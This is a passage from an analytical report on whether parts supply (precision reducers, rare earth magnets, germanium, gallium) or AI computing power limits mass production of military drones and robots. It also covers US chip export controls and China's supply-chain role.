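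The ceilings follow from the bottleneck formula. The study's model humanoid has six planetary and four cycloidal reducers. The world makes about 3 million sufficiently precise planetary reducers and about 2 million cycloidal ones a year, enough of each for 500,000 humanoids. The 12 million strain wave gears made each year are enough for a million. Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders run out at 1.25 million humanoids, roller screws at 1.5 million and servo motors at about 4.5 million. Even a hundredfold rise in robot production would not exhaust the supply of cameras, batteries, wiring and ordinary bearings.

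Those figures assume that robot makers get every suitable part in the world, but other buyers need them too. Robotic arms, for example, use roughly 3.4 million reducers a year, based on 570,000 arms with about six joints each. More dexterous hands would also reduce the number of robots that could be built. Denain and Rivière estimate that a robot with hands as complex as Optimus's could need at least three times as many reducers.

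However, planetary gears, one of the two gear types that set the ceiling, are also the easiest to produce in larger numbers. McKinsey lists strain wave gears among the parts most likely to run short and expects cycloidal gears to scale more easily, while Knuhtsen and colleagues describe low-ratio planetary gears as ordinary industrial goods. The quadruped ceiling implies four planetary and eight strain wave reducers per robot. If all twelve joints used planetary gears, today's output of those gears would be enough for only 250,000 quadrupeds, but many workshops could learn to cut the additional gears.

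Some suppliers already promise much more. The Shanghai firm EYOU sold 95,000 complete robot joints in 2025. It told a state newspaper that it expected to ship over a million in 2026, though this is a seller's forecast (Tao and Zhang, 2026, *Mature component ecosystem fuels China's robotics boom*). Denain and Rivière consider a fourfold increase across all reducers by 2030 a reasonable minimum, and a 10- to 30-fold increase plausible if demand surges.

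Gears also do not limit production at present. The reducer limit is a prediction about a future boom. In 2025 the world built about a thirtieth of the humanoids that its supply of reducers would have allowed, and Denain and Rivière say that most went to research or marketing. Associated Press' *China can build humanoids at scale* (2026) likewise reports that finding buyers is the hard part.

#### Factory building times

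A Chinese company with unlimited money could open a robot factory in 6 to 9 months, though 10 to 12 is more usual. Tesla's car plant in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more. Converting an existing car plant is faster. For example, Ford switched a plant in Louisville to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months.

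Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building the plants would take some 40,000 workers, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000. They base the floor space estimate on the American robot maker Agility's RoboFab plant, assuming it reaches 60% of its target of 10,000 robots a year. RoboFab currently makes 150 to 500 a year. At 500 a year, making 10 million humanoids would require about twelve times as much space.

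Final assembly can be quite simple, however. In *I Toured Unitree's Factory. I'm More Bullish on the West Than Ever*, Chen (2026) saw one or two automated lines in the building where Unitree makes its actuators, and a floor full of workers at old-fashioned winding machines. The company's share prospectus describes assembly as mainly manual. Unitree made almost 32,000 robots in 2025 with machinery worth about $1.7 million on its books, or about $50 per robot, so most of the expensive equipment must belong to its suppliers. An existing Western plant can also increase output quickly. The American company Figure reports going from one humanoid a day to one an hour in under 120 days.

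#### Lessons from wartime

As a check, Denain and Rivière looked at how past surges in demand had changed production. They compared the factor by which output grew each year before and after each surge. The last column shows the "after" factor divided by the "before" factor.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | 2.2 |
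| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0× | 4.65× | 4.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | 1.0× | 1.7× | 1.7 |
| World FPV drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | 1.2 |

The study uses a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2, taken from the most comparable cases. Quadruped output doubles every 10 months, which is 2.3-fold growth a year. Multiplying that by the speed-up gives 3.2- to 5.1-fold growth a year, or a doubling every 5 to 7 months. Extended to the end of 2030, this method gives 10–30 million humanoids a year, while the study's analysis of parts and factories supports only 5–10 million. The second estimate is lower because much of 2028 would go into building capacity.

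Rubber is far above the chosen range and drones are below it. The drone figure of 32% growth a year is hard to accept. According to the study, FPV production rose from artisan workshops to more than 2 million a year, which would take much faster growth. The row may cover drones of all kinds, in which case it understates how quickly a country can expand output of the cheapest weapons.

80,000 Hours' *How quickly could robots scale up?* is more optimistic because it expects costs to fall as production grows. If each doubling of output cuts the cost of a robot by 20%, as happened with solar panels, a thousandfold increase in output would cut it about tenfold, from $100,000 to $10,000. This is a good argument that demand would keep up with supply, but it doesn't explain where the gears would come from in the first few years.

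In the Epoch estimates, Denain and Rivière also assume that ordinary engineers and managers run the expansion. They leave out robots that build robots, which could shorten the timetable once many capable ones exist. They treat the world as a single market, and this assumption would be the first to fail in a war involving China.

### Who makes the parts

McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge* gives regional shares of production capacity for four parts of an actuator:

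| Part | China | Japan | Germany | South Korea | US | Rest of world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent magnets | 90% | 3% | – | – | 3% | 4% |
| Precision bearings | 40% | 25% | 20% | – | – | 15% |
| Encoders and position sensors | 40% | 30% | 15% | – | – | 15% |
| Driver boards and power electronics | 30% | 20% | – | 15% | – | 35% |

A dash means that the country is counted in the rest of the world. McKinsey gives no breakdown by country for reducers, and the company market shares from other sources conflict. China Brief puts Harmonic Drive Systems at about 85% of the world market for strain wave gears in 2023 and Leaderdrive at 15%, which leaves nothing for the smaller Chinese firms that it says hold 1–5% each. The Japanese firm Nabtesco claims about 60% of the market for reducers in medium and large robot joints. Japan clearly leads in precision gears, although the exact percentages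 are doubtful. China also imported four out of five of the planetary roller screws it bought in 2023.

China Brief concludes that Western firms still dominate most segments of the robot supply chain. Tech Buzz China's *On the Ground in China's Humanoid Robotics Moment*, written by Paul Triolo after a factory tour in spring 2026, seems to contradict this. Triolo finds that every American humanoid company depends heavily on Chinese suppliers to produce in volume. Both can be true if Japanese, European and American firms lead in the most precise parts while Chinese firms sell adequate ones in bulk. Gears from China's Leaderdrive sometimes cost a third as much as those from Japan's Harmonic Drive.

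Much of China's capacity to make robot parts in volume comes from its electric car industry. China built 31.3 million vehicles in 2024, about 41% of them battery-electric or plug-in hybrid. An electric car's drive motor uses the same kinds of magnet, bearing and power electronics as a robot's joint, so suppliers with spare tooling can also make robot parts. An executive at the carmaker Chery told Tao and Zhang that about 70% of automotive capabilities carry over to robots. Having suppliers nearby also speeds up design. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Unitree can have a sample of a redesigned actuator within weeks, while a Western company may wait three months or more for a custom motor and gearbox. Car production helps much less with roller screws, strain wave gears and force sensors, which have no close equivalent in a car.

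### A country without Chinese suppliers

Denain and Rivière find that most components do not limit robot production worldwide. Combining their production ceilings with McKinsey's figures for China's share of each component gives a rough estimate of the limits for a country that cannot buy from China. Without China's 40% of encoders, the encoder ceiling would drop from 1.25 million humanoids a year to about 750,000, still more than 40 times the number built worldwide in 2025. Bearings and driver boards would also remain available, though at higher prices. Losing 90% of magnet capacity would be far more serious, because every user of motors would compete for the remaining 10%.

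In April 2025 Elon Musk said that Chinese export licensing for rare earth magnets had affected production of Tesla's Optimus robot. The problem was that Tesla needed permission to buy the magnets, not that the world lacked capacity to make them. The Epoch study gives no ceiling for magnets.

Niko Ciminelli, who co-wrote the SemiAnalysis report, says in ChinaTalk's *The Robots Are Here* (recorded in June 2026) that the United States would need an absurd amount of investment to get even a quarter of the way to catching up in a decade. He adds that many American firms wind their own motors but buy the magnets and aluminium from abroad. His colleague Reyk Knuhtsen points to the machine tools and copper foil that the country no longer makes.

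There are signs that supply chains are moving away from China. Humanoid.guide's *US humanoid supply chain push tests China dependence* reports that the American company 1X makes its own motors in California. According to Figure's *BotQ*, the company's suppliers can scale to 3 million actuators within four years, though this is a promise about capacity and leaves out the source of the magnets. Lin (2026), in *US humanoid supply chains pivot away from China*, sees Taiwanese firms moving from single parts to whole actuators for American customers. Those firms and Japan's gear makers could probably supply the mechanical half of a joint between them. The delivery delays at American drone makers suggest that such a change can be slow, even for machines with no precision gears.

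China is also vulnerable. If Japan stopped selling it gear-grinding machines, Chinese makers of RV reducers could keep their existing lines running but would struggle to add new ones.

### Which military robots need precision joints

Most of the robots now in combat do not need precision reducers. Sobolik, in *Embodied AI*, a report for the Hudson Institute in Washington, opens with the robotic attacks that drew public attention in 2025. They were drone strikes, by Israel on Iranian air defences and by Ukraine on targets in Russia. The main types of machine differ a good deal in how they move:

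| Machine | How it moves | Precision reducers or screws |
|---|---|---|
| FPV quadcopter | Four motors turn propellers directly | None |
| Fixed-wing attack drone | A motor or engine turns a propeller, and small servos tilt the control surfaces | Usually none; simple gears are enough |
| Uncrewed boat | Engine or motor, with a rudder or steerable jet | None |
| Wheeled or tracked ground robot | Motors drive the wheels through ordinary gears | Only in a manipulator arm, if it has one |
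| Guided missile | Actuators turn the fins | A few per missile |
| Quadruped | About twelve powered joints | About twelve; low-ratio planetary gears will do |
| Humanoid | 20 to 40 joints, plus hands | 20 to 40 or more |

Quadrupeds are the legged robots most likely to matter soon, because companies already buy them for inspection, security and surveillance. Humanoids have not yet proved useful in warehouses, let alone in battle.

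For drones, Denain and Rivière expect propellers, and possibly chips, to run short first, and they consider propellers much easier to scale than gears. Drone makers can also expand before anyone has built a large factory for them. Building a million quadrupeds a year would take more reducers than the world now makes for the purpose, whereas FPV makers have already built more than two million quadcopters in a year.

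## The case that computing power and AI are the limit

Engineers have long been able to build machines stronger and more precise than a human arm, but they could not give them a human operator's judgement. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues from this history that hardware follows once the control is good enough. Industrial arms have existed for over half a century, but they could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance, which was expensive. Machines with a person at the controls did far better. Operators have used remote manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and later used remote-controlled machines to build underwater structures and perform surgery. Employers paid for remote operation only where a person could not be present, because each machine still needed its own operator.

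Binder expects companies to build general-purpose machines in large numbers once AI can take the operator's place. He thinks fairly crude hardware would do. Amputees have farmed and welded with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid, cable-operated fingers and no sense of touch, and robot hands are already better. A $30,000 robot would also pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, if it worked around the clock and replaced labour that costs $30 an hour.

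The FPV drone fits this history well. Its skill comes from its pilot, and like other remotely controlled machines, it ties up one trained person for each flight and fails when the enemy jams the radio link. Better AI would remove both limits without changing the motors or the frame.

Binder's argument explains why the world has so few capable robots today better than it predicts how many an army could build next year. He assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work, and he writes that current systems are not close to that. Once such AI arrives, he expects investors to outbid each other for machine tools and builders, and total production to take several years to double. During those years hardware would again be the limit, much as Denain and Rivière found for robots.

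Binder is also not very worried about minerals. Mining makes up only about 1% of output in the automated economy he models, so even a large rise in its cost would slow growth only a little. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an economics paper on AI's supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) warns that losing such a cheap input altogether would still do serious harm. The two views are compatible because Binder describes an economy that has had time to open its own mines and refineries, while Akimitsu describes a buyer whose supplier stops selling before it has done so.

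### Chips as the basis of national power

In national strategy, the argument that computing power is the limit is mostly about chips in data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that advanced AI chips may come to define a nation's power. They reason that enough capable AI agents could match a skilled workforce, so a country's strength would depend on how good its AI is and how many chips are available to run it. They compare chips to uranium in the nuclear age, a physical input that states can track, guard and deny to others.

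Their military argument is that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could speed up the research behind every later weapons programme. The possible results they list include a cyberweapon that destroys a country's critical infrastructure, sensors that reveal hidden submarines, and next-generation drones. A cyberweapon needs little hardware beyond a data centre, so computing power could be the binding constraint on it, but sensors and drones would still have to be manufactured.

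Hendrycks and his co-authors accept that military power also depends on manufacturing. They point out that Britain introduced the first tanks in the First World War, but Germany adopted them more systematically by the Second. Even if superintelligence designed a complete missile defence, the speed of building it may depend on the industrial capacity a country already has. They want states to guarantee their drone supply chains, because many rely on Chinese components that China could withhold at a decisive moment. In a passage on espionage, they suggest that superpowers compete in chip production for economic strength and in drone manufacturing for military power. Although their strategy is built around compute, they treat drone parts as a separate requirement.

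American export controls on chips rest on a similar belief about AI and power. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* explains that the controls cover all of China, not only its military, because China's policy of "military-civil fusion" ties commercial technology companies closely to the armed forces. Any chip a Chinese company buys could therefore end up being used by the military.

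### The computer on the drone

Developers train a drone's vision model in advance on large processors, and the finished model can run on a small board, so the drone carries none of these data-centre chips in flight. Following a vehicle that the pilot has marked takes little computation. Recognising vehicles without a pilot's help takes more, as does navigating without satellites by comparing the camera image with a stored map. Telling decoys from real targets, or dividing targets among the drones in a swarm, can take more still.

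Drones on both sides of the war in Ukraine carry Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer module for robots. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in June 2025 that Russia's V2U attack drone carries one on a board from the Chinese firm Leetop, and uses it to search for targets and to navigate by camera. Ukraine flies the American Skydio X10, a reconnaissance drone that combines an Orin with a Qualcomm processor. Nvidia cut the price of the cheapest Orin developer kit to $249 in December 2024. Much less is public about the processors in Chinese military drones, but Chinese firms such as Rockchip and Huawei design their own small AI chips.

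A complete drone guidance kit costs more than its processor. In 2025 the Pentagon ordered 33,000 kits for Ukraine from Auterion for nearly $50 million, or about $1,500 each. The kit steers a drone through the last stretch of its flight to a moving target, even if jamming cuts the pilot's link.

Such a kit can multiply the value of each drone. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that reach their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. These figures are rough, and an enemy who adapts could lower them. The calculation below uses the midpoint of each range and assumes a $500 drone with 40 grams of magnets.

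| | Piloted drone | Same drone with a $1,500 kit |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $500 | $2,000 |
| Share that hit | 15% | 75% |
| Drones used per hit | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Cost per hit | $3,300 | $2,700 |
| Magnets used per hit | 267 g | 53 g |

The kit saves a modest amount of money, but it cuts the magnets, motors and batteries used per hit by four-fifths. For an army short of magnets, better AI would therefore have much the same effect as a fivefold increase in magnet supply. This is the best military argument for putting AI first. The gain is limited, because no drone can hit more than 100% of the time. Once most drones are autonomous, further gains have to come from building more of them, or from AI that chooses more valuable targets.

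A shortage of AI processors does not seem to have held up drone production so far. Ukraine depends on China for the AT7456E, but that is a display chip and does no AI work. Russia obtained Orin modules despite Western sanctions, probably because they are small, cheap and sold worldwide for civilian robots.

Data centres could make drone autonomy kits more expensive by competing for memory. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reported in December 2026 that memory makers are shifting production towards AI components, which reduces the supply for consumer electronics and pushes up prices. Drone computers use the same ordinary kinds of memory as phones and tablets, but an army would outbid a phone maker for the few gigabytes it needs per drone.

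### American chip controls in December 2026

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and Chinese firms soon found ways around the rules. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes two early weaknesses. Developers could get further by combining many weaker chips than the rules allowed for, and the rules relied too much on limiting the speed of links between chips, a speed that manufacturers could understate or leave adjustable after sale. In September 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made in China by SMIC, much more advanced than the 14/16-nanometre level to which the controls were supposed to limit Chinese chipmaking.

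American policy then loosened. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip, to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. The details came in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule in force since 15 January 2026. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse such licences, and now they decide case by case. Among the conditions are these:

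- The seller may ship China no more than half as many units of a chip as it has shipped to customers in the United States.
- An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that barred organisations cannot use the chips remotely.
- Existing bans on military users and military uses still apply.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* warns that these sales improve China's ability to develop frontier models by giving it high-end chips it would not otherwise have.

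Other decisions in 2026 tightened the controls on Chinese companies abroad. In June, Holland & Knight (2026), an American law firm, reported new government guidance that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or parent in China, wherever the company is located. This did not cover remote access, in which a Chinese customer rents chips in someone else's data centre. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to avoid the limits on physical shipments.

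Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule requires exporters to obtain a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. Linked data centres count as one. Companies that already provide more than the limit to Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on.

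*No Red Flags*, a SemiAnalysis report published on 4 December (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including networking and cooling, that would be between 750,000 and a million chips. The report's public evidence comes from customs records. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, and China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. The difference includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But servers that reached China through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000–450,000 each, which suggests AI hardware. SemiAnalysis puts this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

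The November rule is already having some effect. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has had its manufacturers stop sending AI servers to the Southeast Asian countries named in the rule, and that banks have frozen loans for related projects. They also note that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad.

Evidence about the Chinese military itself is thinner. A Reuters report by Baptista (2026), *Exclusive-PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, found that a university with deep ties to the People's Liberation Army bought H200s in October 2026. News Made Clear's *Blacklisted Chinese university announces deal for Nvidia AI chips* (2026) puts the purchase at two cards for 874,700 yuan, or roughly $60,000 each. Two cards could not train a leading language model, which takes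 many thousands, but they are ample for training the kind of small vision model that guides a drone.

Chip controls could therefore slow the large models that a general staff might use to plan operations, sift intelligence or find weaknesses in enemy networks, although no public measurement shows by how much. They can do little to stop China from putting target recognition on a drone, because that takes only a few good processors for training and a cheap chip on board.

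### Minerals in the chip supply chain

Compute and minerals are not entirely separate, although setting one against the other assumes they are. Akimitsu measured how concentrated each layer of the AI supply chain is with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage market shares. A market with one supplier scores 100², or 10,000. The third column shows 10,000 divided by the score, which is the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce that score.

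| Layer | Index | Equal-sized suppliers | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier AI models | 1,150 | 8.7 | About a dozen companies |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 | Several companies |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 | Three companies |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 | One company, with almost 90% |
| Rare earth processing | 8,100 | 1.2 | Mainly China |
| Gallium production | 9,800 | 1.0 | Almost only China |
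| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1.0 | One company |

The mineral rows count each country as one supplier. The rare earth score corresponds to a Chinese share of 90%. With the IEA's figure of 85% for 2025 instead, China's share would contribute about 7,200 to the score.

Each side controls some of these layers. ASML in the Netherlands makes the lithography machines that print circuits on chips, and TSMC in Taiwan does most of the packaging. China controls the minerals, and Akimitsu attributes its lead to refining rather than to its mineral deposits.

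A high score shows that buyers have few suppliers to choose from. It leaves out how much of each mineral AI hardware needs, which is generally little:

- **Gallium.** AI processors are silicon, but the optical links between servers use lasers made from gallium compounds, and some efficient power supplies use gallium nitride.
- **Germanium.** Besides optical fibre, it goes into some of the fast transistors that drive optical links.
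- **Rare earths.** Strong magnets position the silicon wafer inside a lithography machine, and they also sit in hard disks and many cooling fans. Chipmakers polish wafers and glass with cerium oxide.

A mineral cut-off would slow the construction of new data centres and chip plants, but those already running could continue until they needed spare parts. An attack drone uses up its magnets in a single flight, so a rare earth ban would probably affect a drone force at war well before it affected the computing that supports it.

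In the rare earth controls it announced on 9 October 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce said it would decide case by case whether to allow rare earth exports used to develop or make logic chips at 14 nanometres or below, memory chips with 256 or more layers, the equipment to produce either, or AI with potential military uses. The 14-nanometre threshold covers every leading data-centre processor and the 8-nanometre chip in a Jetson Orin. Case-by-case review would let Chinese officials delay a chipmaker's supplies and ask what its chips are for, though it is not a ban.

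These clauses have had little time to work. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, China agreed in November 2025 to suspend the October controls if the United States paused a rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies. As of 6 December 2026, several of the Chinese suspensions run only until January 2027.

### How a compute shortage would look

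In late 2025, Ukraine did not show the signs expected if onboard computers were the bottleneck. Finished drones were not piling up in warehouses waiting for guidance boards, and boards did not take longer to arrive than motors or cameras. Only a small percentage of its tactical drones could lock on to a target, but the others still flew, with human pilots.

That small percentage could have several causes. If units want the kits and cannot get them, supply is the limit. If they can get the kits but prefer to spend the money on more ordinary drones, the software is not yet good enough to justify its price. Pilot numbers also help identify the limit. A brigade with more drones than trained pilots cannot control them all, and autonomy would let it use the spare drones at once, without more magnet material.

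A shortage of data-centre compute would be harder to see. One sign would be an army that has plenty of drones but cannot process its satellite and aerial images fast enough to find targets for them. Stronger evidence would come from a country that lost access to chips but kept the same supply of parts, if its drones then hit less often or adapted more slowly to new jamming.

China comes closest to testing whether computing power is the limit, since it makes nearly all the parts but faces restrictions on the chips. If Chinese forces had plenty of drones but poor target recognition and slow planning, that would be strong evidence for the compute-first view. But China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its autonomous weapons have no combat record.

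## How much material would a large autonomous force need?

An army that builds 7 million small attack drones in a year needs between 140 and 420 tonnes of magnets for their motors. China's electric car makers use that much in two days or less. The claim that minerals limit autonomous weapons depends on how military demand compares with civilian use. The amount of material in one machine is often an estimate, so most of the results below are ranges.

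### Magnets in small drones

CSIS puts the magnet content of a small motor at 5 to 15 grams, so a quadcopter with four motors needs 20 to 60 grams. *Project Swarm* (2026), a plan by the American magnet maker MP Materials to pool orders from drone companies, assumes 50 grams per drone. The company calls this figure illustrative, and it has little reason to underestimate demand because it sells magnets.

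Shops that sell drone motors list the weight of the whole motor, which allows a rough check. A small racing motor in MyFPVStore's *Brotherhobby 2207.5 7LE 7th Anniversary Edition Motor* weighs 33.5 grams with its wires, so 15 grams of magnet would be almost half of it. The motor in RCDrone's *DarwinFPV 2807 Brushless Motor*, meant for somewhat larger FPV drones, weighs 55.7 grams, and its dimensions give a tighter limit. The magnets have to fit in the ring between the fixed coils, which are 28 millimetres across and 7 millimetres tall, and the outside of the motor, which is 33 millimetres across. NdFeB weighs about 7.5 grams per cubic centimetre. If magnet filled the whole ring to the height of the coils, it would weigh

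**π × (1.65² − 1.40²) × 0.7 cm³ × 7.5 g/cm³ ≈ 12.6 g**

The motor's outer wall and an air gap take up some of that space, so the true figure is probably 6 to 9 grams. CSIS's range therefore looks sound, and most FPV drones probably fall in its lower half.

At 20 to 60 grams of magnets per drone, 200,000 drones need 4 to 12 tonnes. The million drones that the US Army wants to acquire over two to three years need 20 to 60 tonnes. Denain and Rivière consider a yearly world output of at least 300 million drones ambitious but possible by the end of 2030, and 300 million drones need 6,000 to 18,000 tonnes.

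### Magnet supply with and without China

China made about 330,000 tonnes of NdFeB magnets in 2025, according to *2025 NdFeB Market* (2025) by SMM, a Chinese metals data firm. The IEA puts China's share of sintered magnet production at 94% in 2024. If that share also held for all NdFeB magnets in 2025, the world made about 351,000 tonnes, including about 21,000 outside China. SMM's figure includes blanks, which still have to be cut and ground, so the tonnage of finished magnets is lower. *The Global Rare Earth Magnets Market 2026-2036*, from the market research seller Market Publishers, gives a similar total of nearly 385,000 tonnes for world demand in 2025.

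Japan produces most of the 21,000 tonnes. The IEA's *Rare Earth Elements* puts Japan's share of world sintered magnet production at about 5%, which leaves about 1% for all other countries outside China.

The table compares these totals with the magnets needed for one year's production of different machines. The rows at 2,100 tonnes show how many machines would use a tenth of non-Chinese output.

| Built in one year | Magnets needed | Share of world output | Share of output outside China |
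|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 quadcopters | 4–12 t | under 0.01% | under 0.1% |
| 7 million quadcopters | 140–420 t | about 0.1% | 0.7–2% |
| 35–105 million quadcopters | 2,100 t | 0.6% | 10% |
| 300 million quadcopters | 6,000–18,000 t | 2–5% | 29–86% |
| 1 million quadrupeds | 600–1,200 t | 0.2–0.3% | 3–6% |
| 0.5–1 million humanoids | 2,100 t | 0.6% | 10% |
| 10 million humanoids | 20,000–40,000 t | 6–11% | 95–190% |

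Quadcopters need only a trivial tonnage of magnets at any scale a single army has reached. Even without magnets from China, the need becomes large only above 35 million drones a year, more than twice the 16 million drones of all kinds that the world built in 2025. One modest factory could make enough magnets for the quadcopters used in a big war. MP Materials' plant in Fort Worth is meant to make about 1,000 tonnes of magnets a year, according to Community Impact's *MP Materials commences production of rare earth magnets* (2025). If drone makers got all of that output, they could build 17 to 50 million quadcopters with it.

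Drone makers have not asked for much material. Adamas Intelligence's *MP Materials' Project Swarm pools U.S. drone and robotics demand* reports that MP Materials has capped their reservations at about two million drones a year. At 50 grams of material per drone, that is 100 tonnes, or 1% of the 10,000 tonnes planned for the company's new factory. Manufacturing Dive says the cap applies to each manufacturer, in which case the total could be several times higher.

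S&P Global's *Drones emerge as the fastest-growing REE demand segment* (2026) cites a much larger estimate of the magnets in drones, 3,000 to 8,000 tonnes in 2025, from the market data firm Rare Earth Exchanges. That would be 190 to 500 grams for each of 16 million drones. A small FPV drone cannot contain that much, because four of the 33.5-gram motors weigh 134 grams in total. The estimate may include many farm and cargo drones with heavy motors, or be based on a different count of drones. Even at 190 to 500 grams each, 7 million drones would need 1,300 to 3,500 tonnes of magnets, or 6–17% of non-Chinese output.

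Large military drones need far more magnet material than small ones. The IEA calculates that the 57,000 tonnes of magnets China exported in 2025 would be enough for 1.5 million surveillance drones. That is 38 kilograms each, so the agency must mean full-sized aircraft. Ten thousand of these would need about 380 tonnes, nearly as much as 7 million quadcopters at 60 grams each.

### Magnets in legged robots

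A humanoid robot contains 2 to 4 kilograms of NdFeB magnet in more than 40 motors, according to both SMM and Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand*. Their wording is so similar that they probably rely on the same original estimate. Argus Media also cites a forecast that 890,000 humanoids will need 3,200 tonnes in 2030, or 3.6 kilograms each, which is near the top of the range. At 2 to 4 kilograms, one humanoid uses as much magnet as 33 to 200 quadcopters.

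The same figures imply 50 to 100 grams per motor. At that rate, a quadruped with twelve powered joints would need 0.6 to 1.2 kilograms, the range used in the table's quadruped row. This estimate could be too low, since a quadruped lacks the small finger and wrist motors that bring down the average.

These weights can also be used to estimate how far magnet supply would limit robot production, which Denain and Rivière's study does not include. If robot makers bought every magnet made outside China, they could build about 5 to 10 million humanoids a year. The world's existing supply of precision reducers is enough for only 500,000. Even a country cut off from China would therefore run out of reducers well before magnets, unless other magnet users kept more than nine-tenths of the supply, as carmakers and makers of industrial motors might well do.

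### Germanium in lenses

We can estimate how much germanium a thermal camera contains from the size of its lenses. Germanium weighs 5.3 grams per cubic centimetre, so a lens 20 millimetres across and 3 millimetres thick on average, a plausible size for a small drone camera, weighs about 5 grams. A camera with two such lenses contains about 10 grams. Lens makers also grind away some of the crystal, though they can recycle the waste.

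On that assumption, 200,000 cameras would need 2 tonnes of germanium and 7 million would need 70 tonnes. World output is uncertain but probably in the low hundreds of tonnes a year, so 7 million cameras would take a large part of a year's supply. China makes about 91% of the primary metal, so other countries' output might be 10 to 30 tonnes a year, enough for one to three million cameras if none went to optical fibre or night-vision sights.

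These are rough guesses, and a lens half as wide and half as thick would weigh only an eighth as much. Still, they suggest that an army fitting thermal cameras to every drone would run short of germanium long before neodymium. If it fitted them to only one drone in twenty, a fleet of 7 million would need 3.5 tonnes of germanium.

The fibre that some FPV drones unspool behind them adds very little germanium. Only the fibre's core, which is about 9 micrometres across, contains any. Ten kilometres of core weigh 1.4 grams, and most of that is silica glass.

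### Gallium in radars and magnets

The best-known figure for military gallium use is 77 kilograms for one THAAD missile defence battery. That figure probably includes metal lost in making the radar chips, since the gallium nitride layer on a chip is only a few thousandths of a millimetre thick. A hundred batteries, far more than any country operates, would take 7.7 tonnes, or about 1% of the nearly 700 tonnes the world uses each year.

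That amount is large for a country without Chinese supplies. If China makes 99% of primary gallium, the rest of the world makes about 7 tonnes a year. That is less than those hundred batteries would need, and about 40% of what American companies used in 2025. Recycled metal increases the supply, and no government would order a hundred batteries at once, but building some radars could still leave too little gallium for others, which is not true of quadcopters and neodymium. A jammer uses similar amplifiers in much smaller numbers, so it should need a small fraction of a THAAD battery's gallium.

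Most of the gallium in a cheap drone is probably in its motors. Magnet makers use 36% of the world's gallium, or about 250 tonnes, in some 350,000 tonnes of magnets. Gallium therefore averages 0.07% of the magnets' weight, although some grades contain none. At that average, a quadcopter's magnets would hold 14 to 43 milligrams, and the magnets for 7 million quadcopters would hold 100 to 300 kilograms, as much as one to four THAAD batteries contain.

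### Why tonnage can mislead

#### Shapes and grades

A factory that makes thousands of tonnes of magnets may not make any that fit a drone. Both of the small motors above use thin, curved magnets of a grade called N52H. The 52 indicates the magnet's strength, which is near the top of what manufacturers sell, and the H means it works up to about 120°C. A plant that makes blocks for car motors needs different tooling to make thin, curved magnets, and it probably wastes more material grinding them.

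MP Materials says that drone makers need different magnets for each model and buy few of them during development, which makes them hard to serve from a factory built to supply car companies. A drone firm could therefore wait months for 2 tonnes of magnets even if the industry as a whole had thousands of tonnes of spare capacity.

#### Heat and dysprosium

Comparing supply and demand by tonnage also assumes that all rare earths are equally scarce. Adamas Intelligence's *Rare Earth Magnet Market Outlook to 2040* (2026) puts China's recent share of refined dysprosium and terbium at over 99%, compared with 94% for magnets as a whole. If drone motors need these heavy rare earths, the supply outside China is far tighter than the table indicates.

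The evidence is mixed on whether drone motors need dysprosium and terbium. S&P Global describes both as essential to the motors' heat-resistant magnets. The DarwinFPV motor weighs 56 grams and can draw more than a kilowatt at full power, so its magnets can get hot. But an attack drone flies once, for minutes, and its propellers blow air past the motors. A buyer could accept magnets that weaken a little by the end of that flight.

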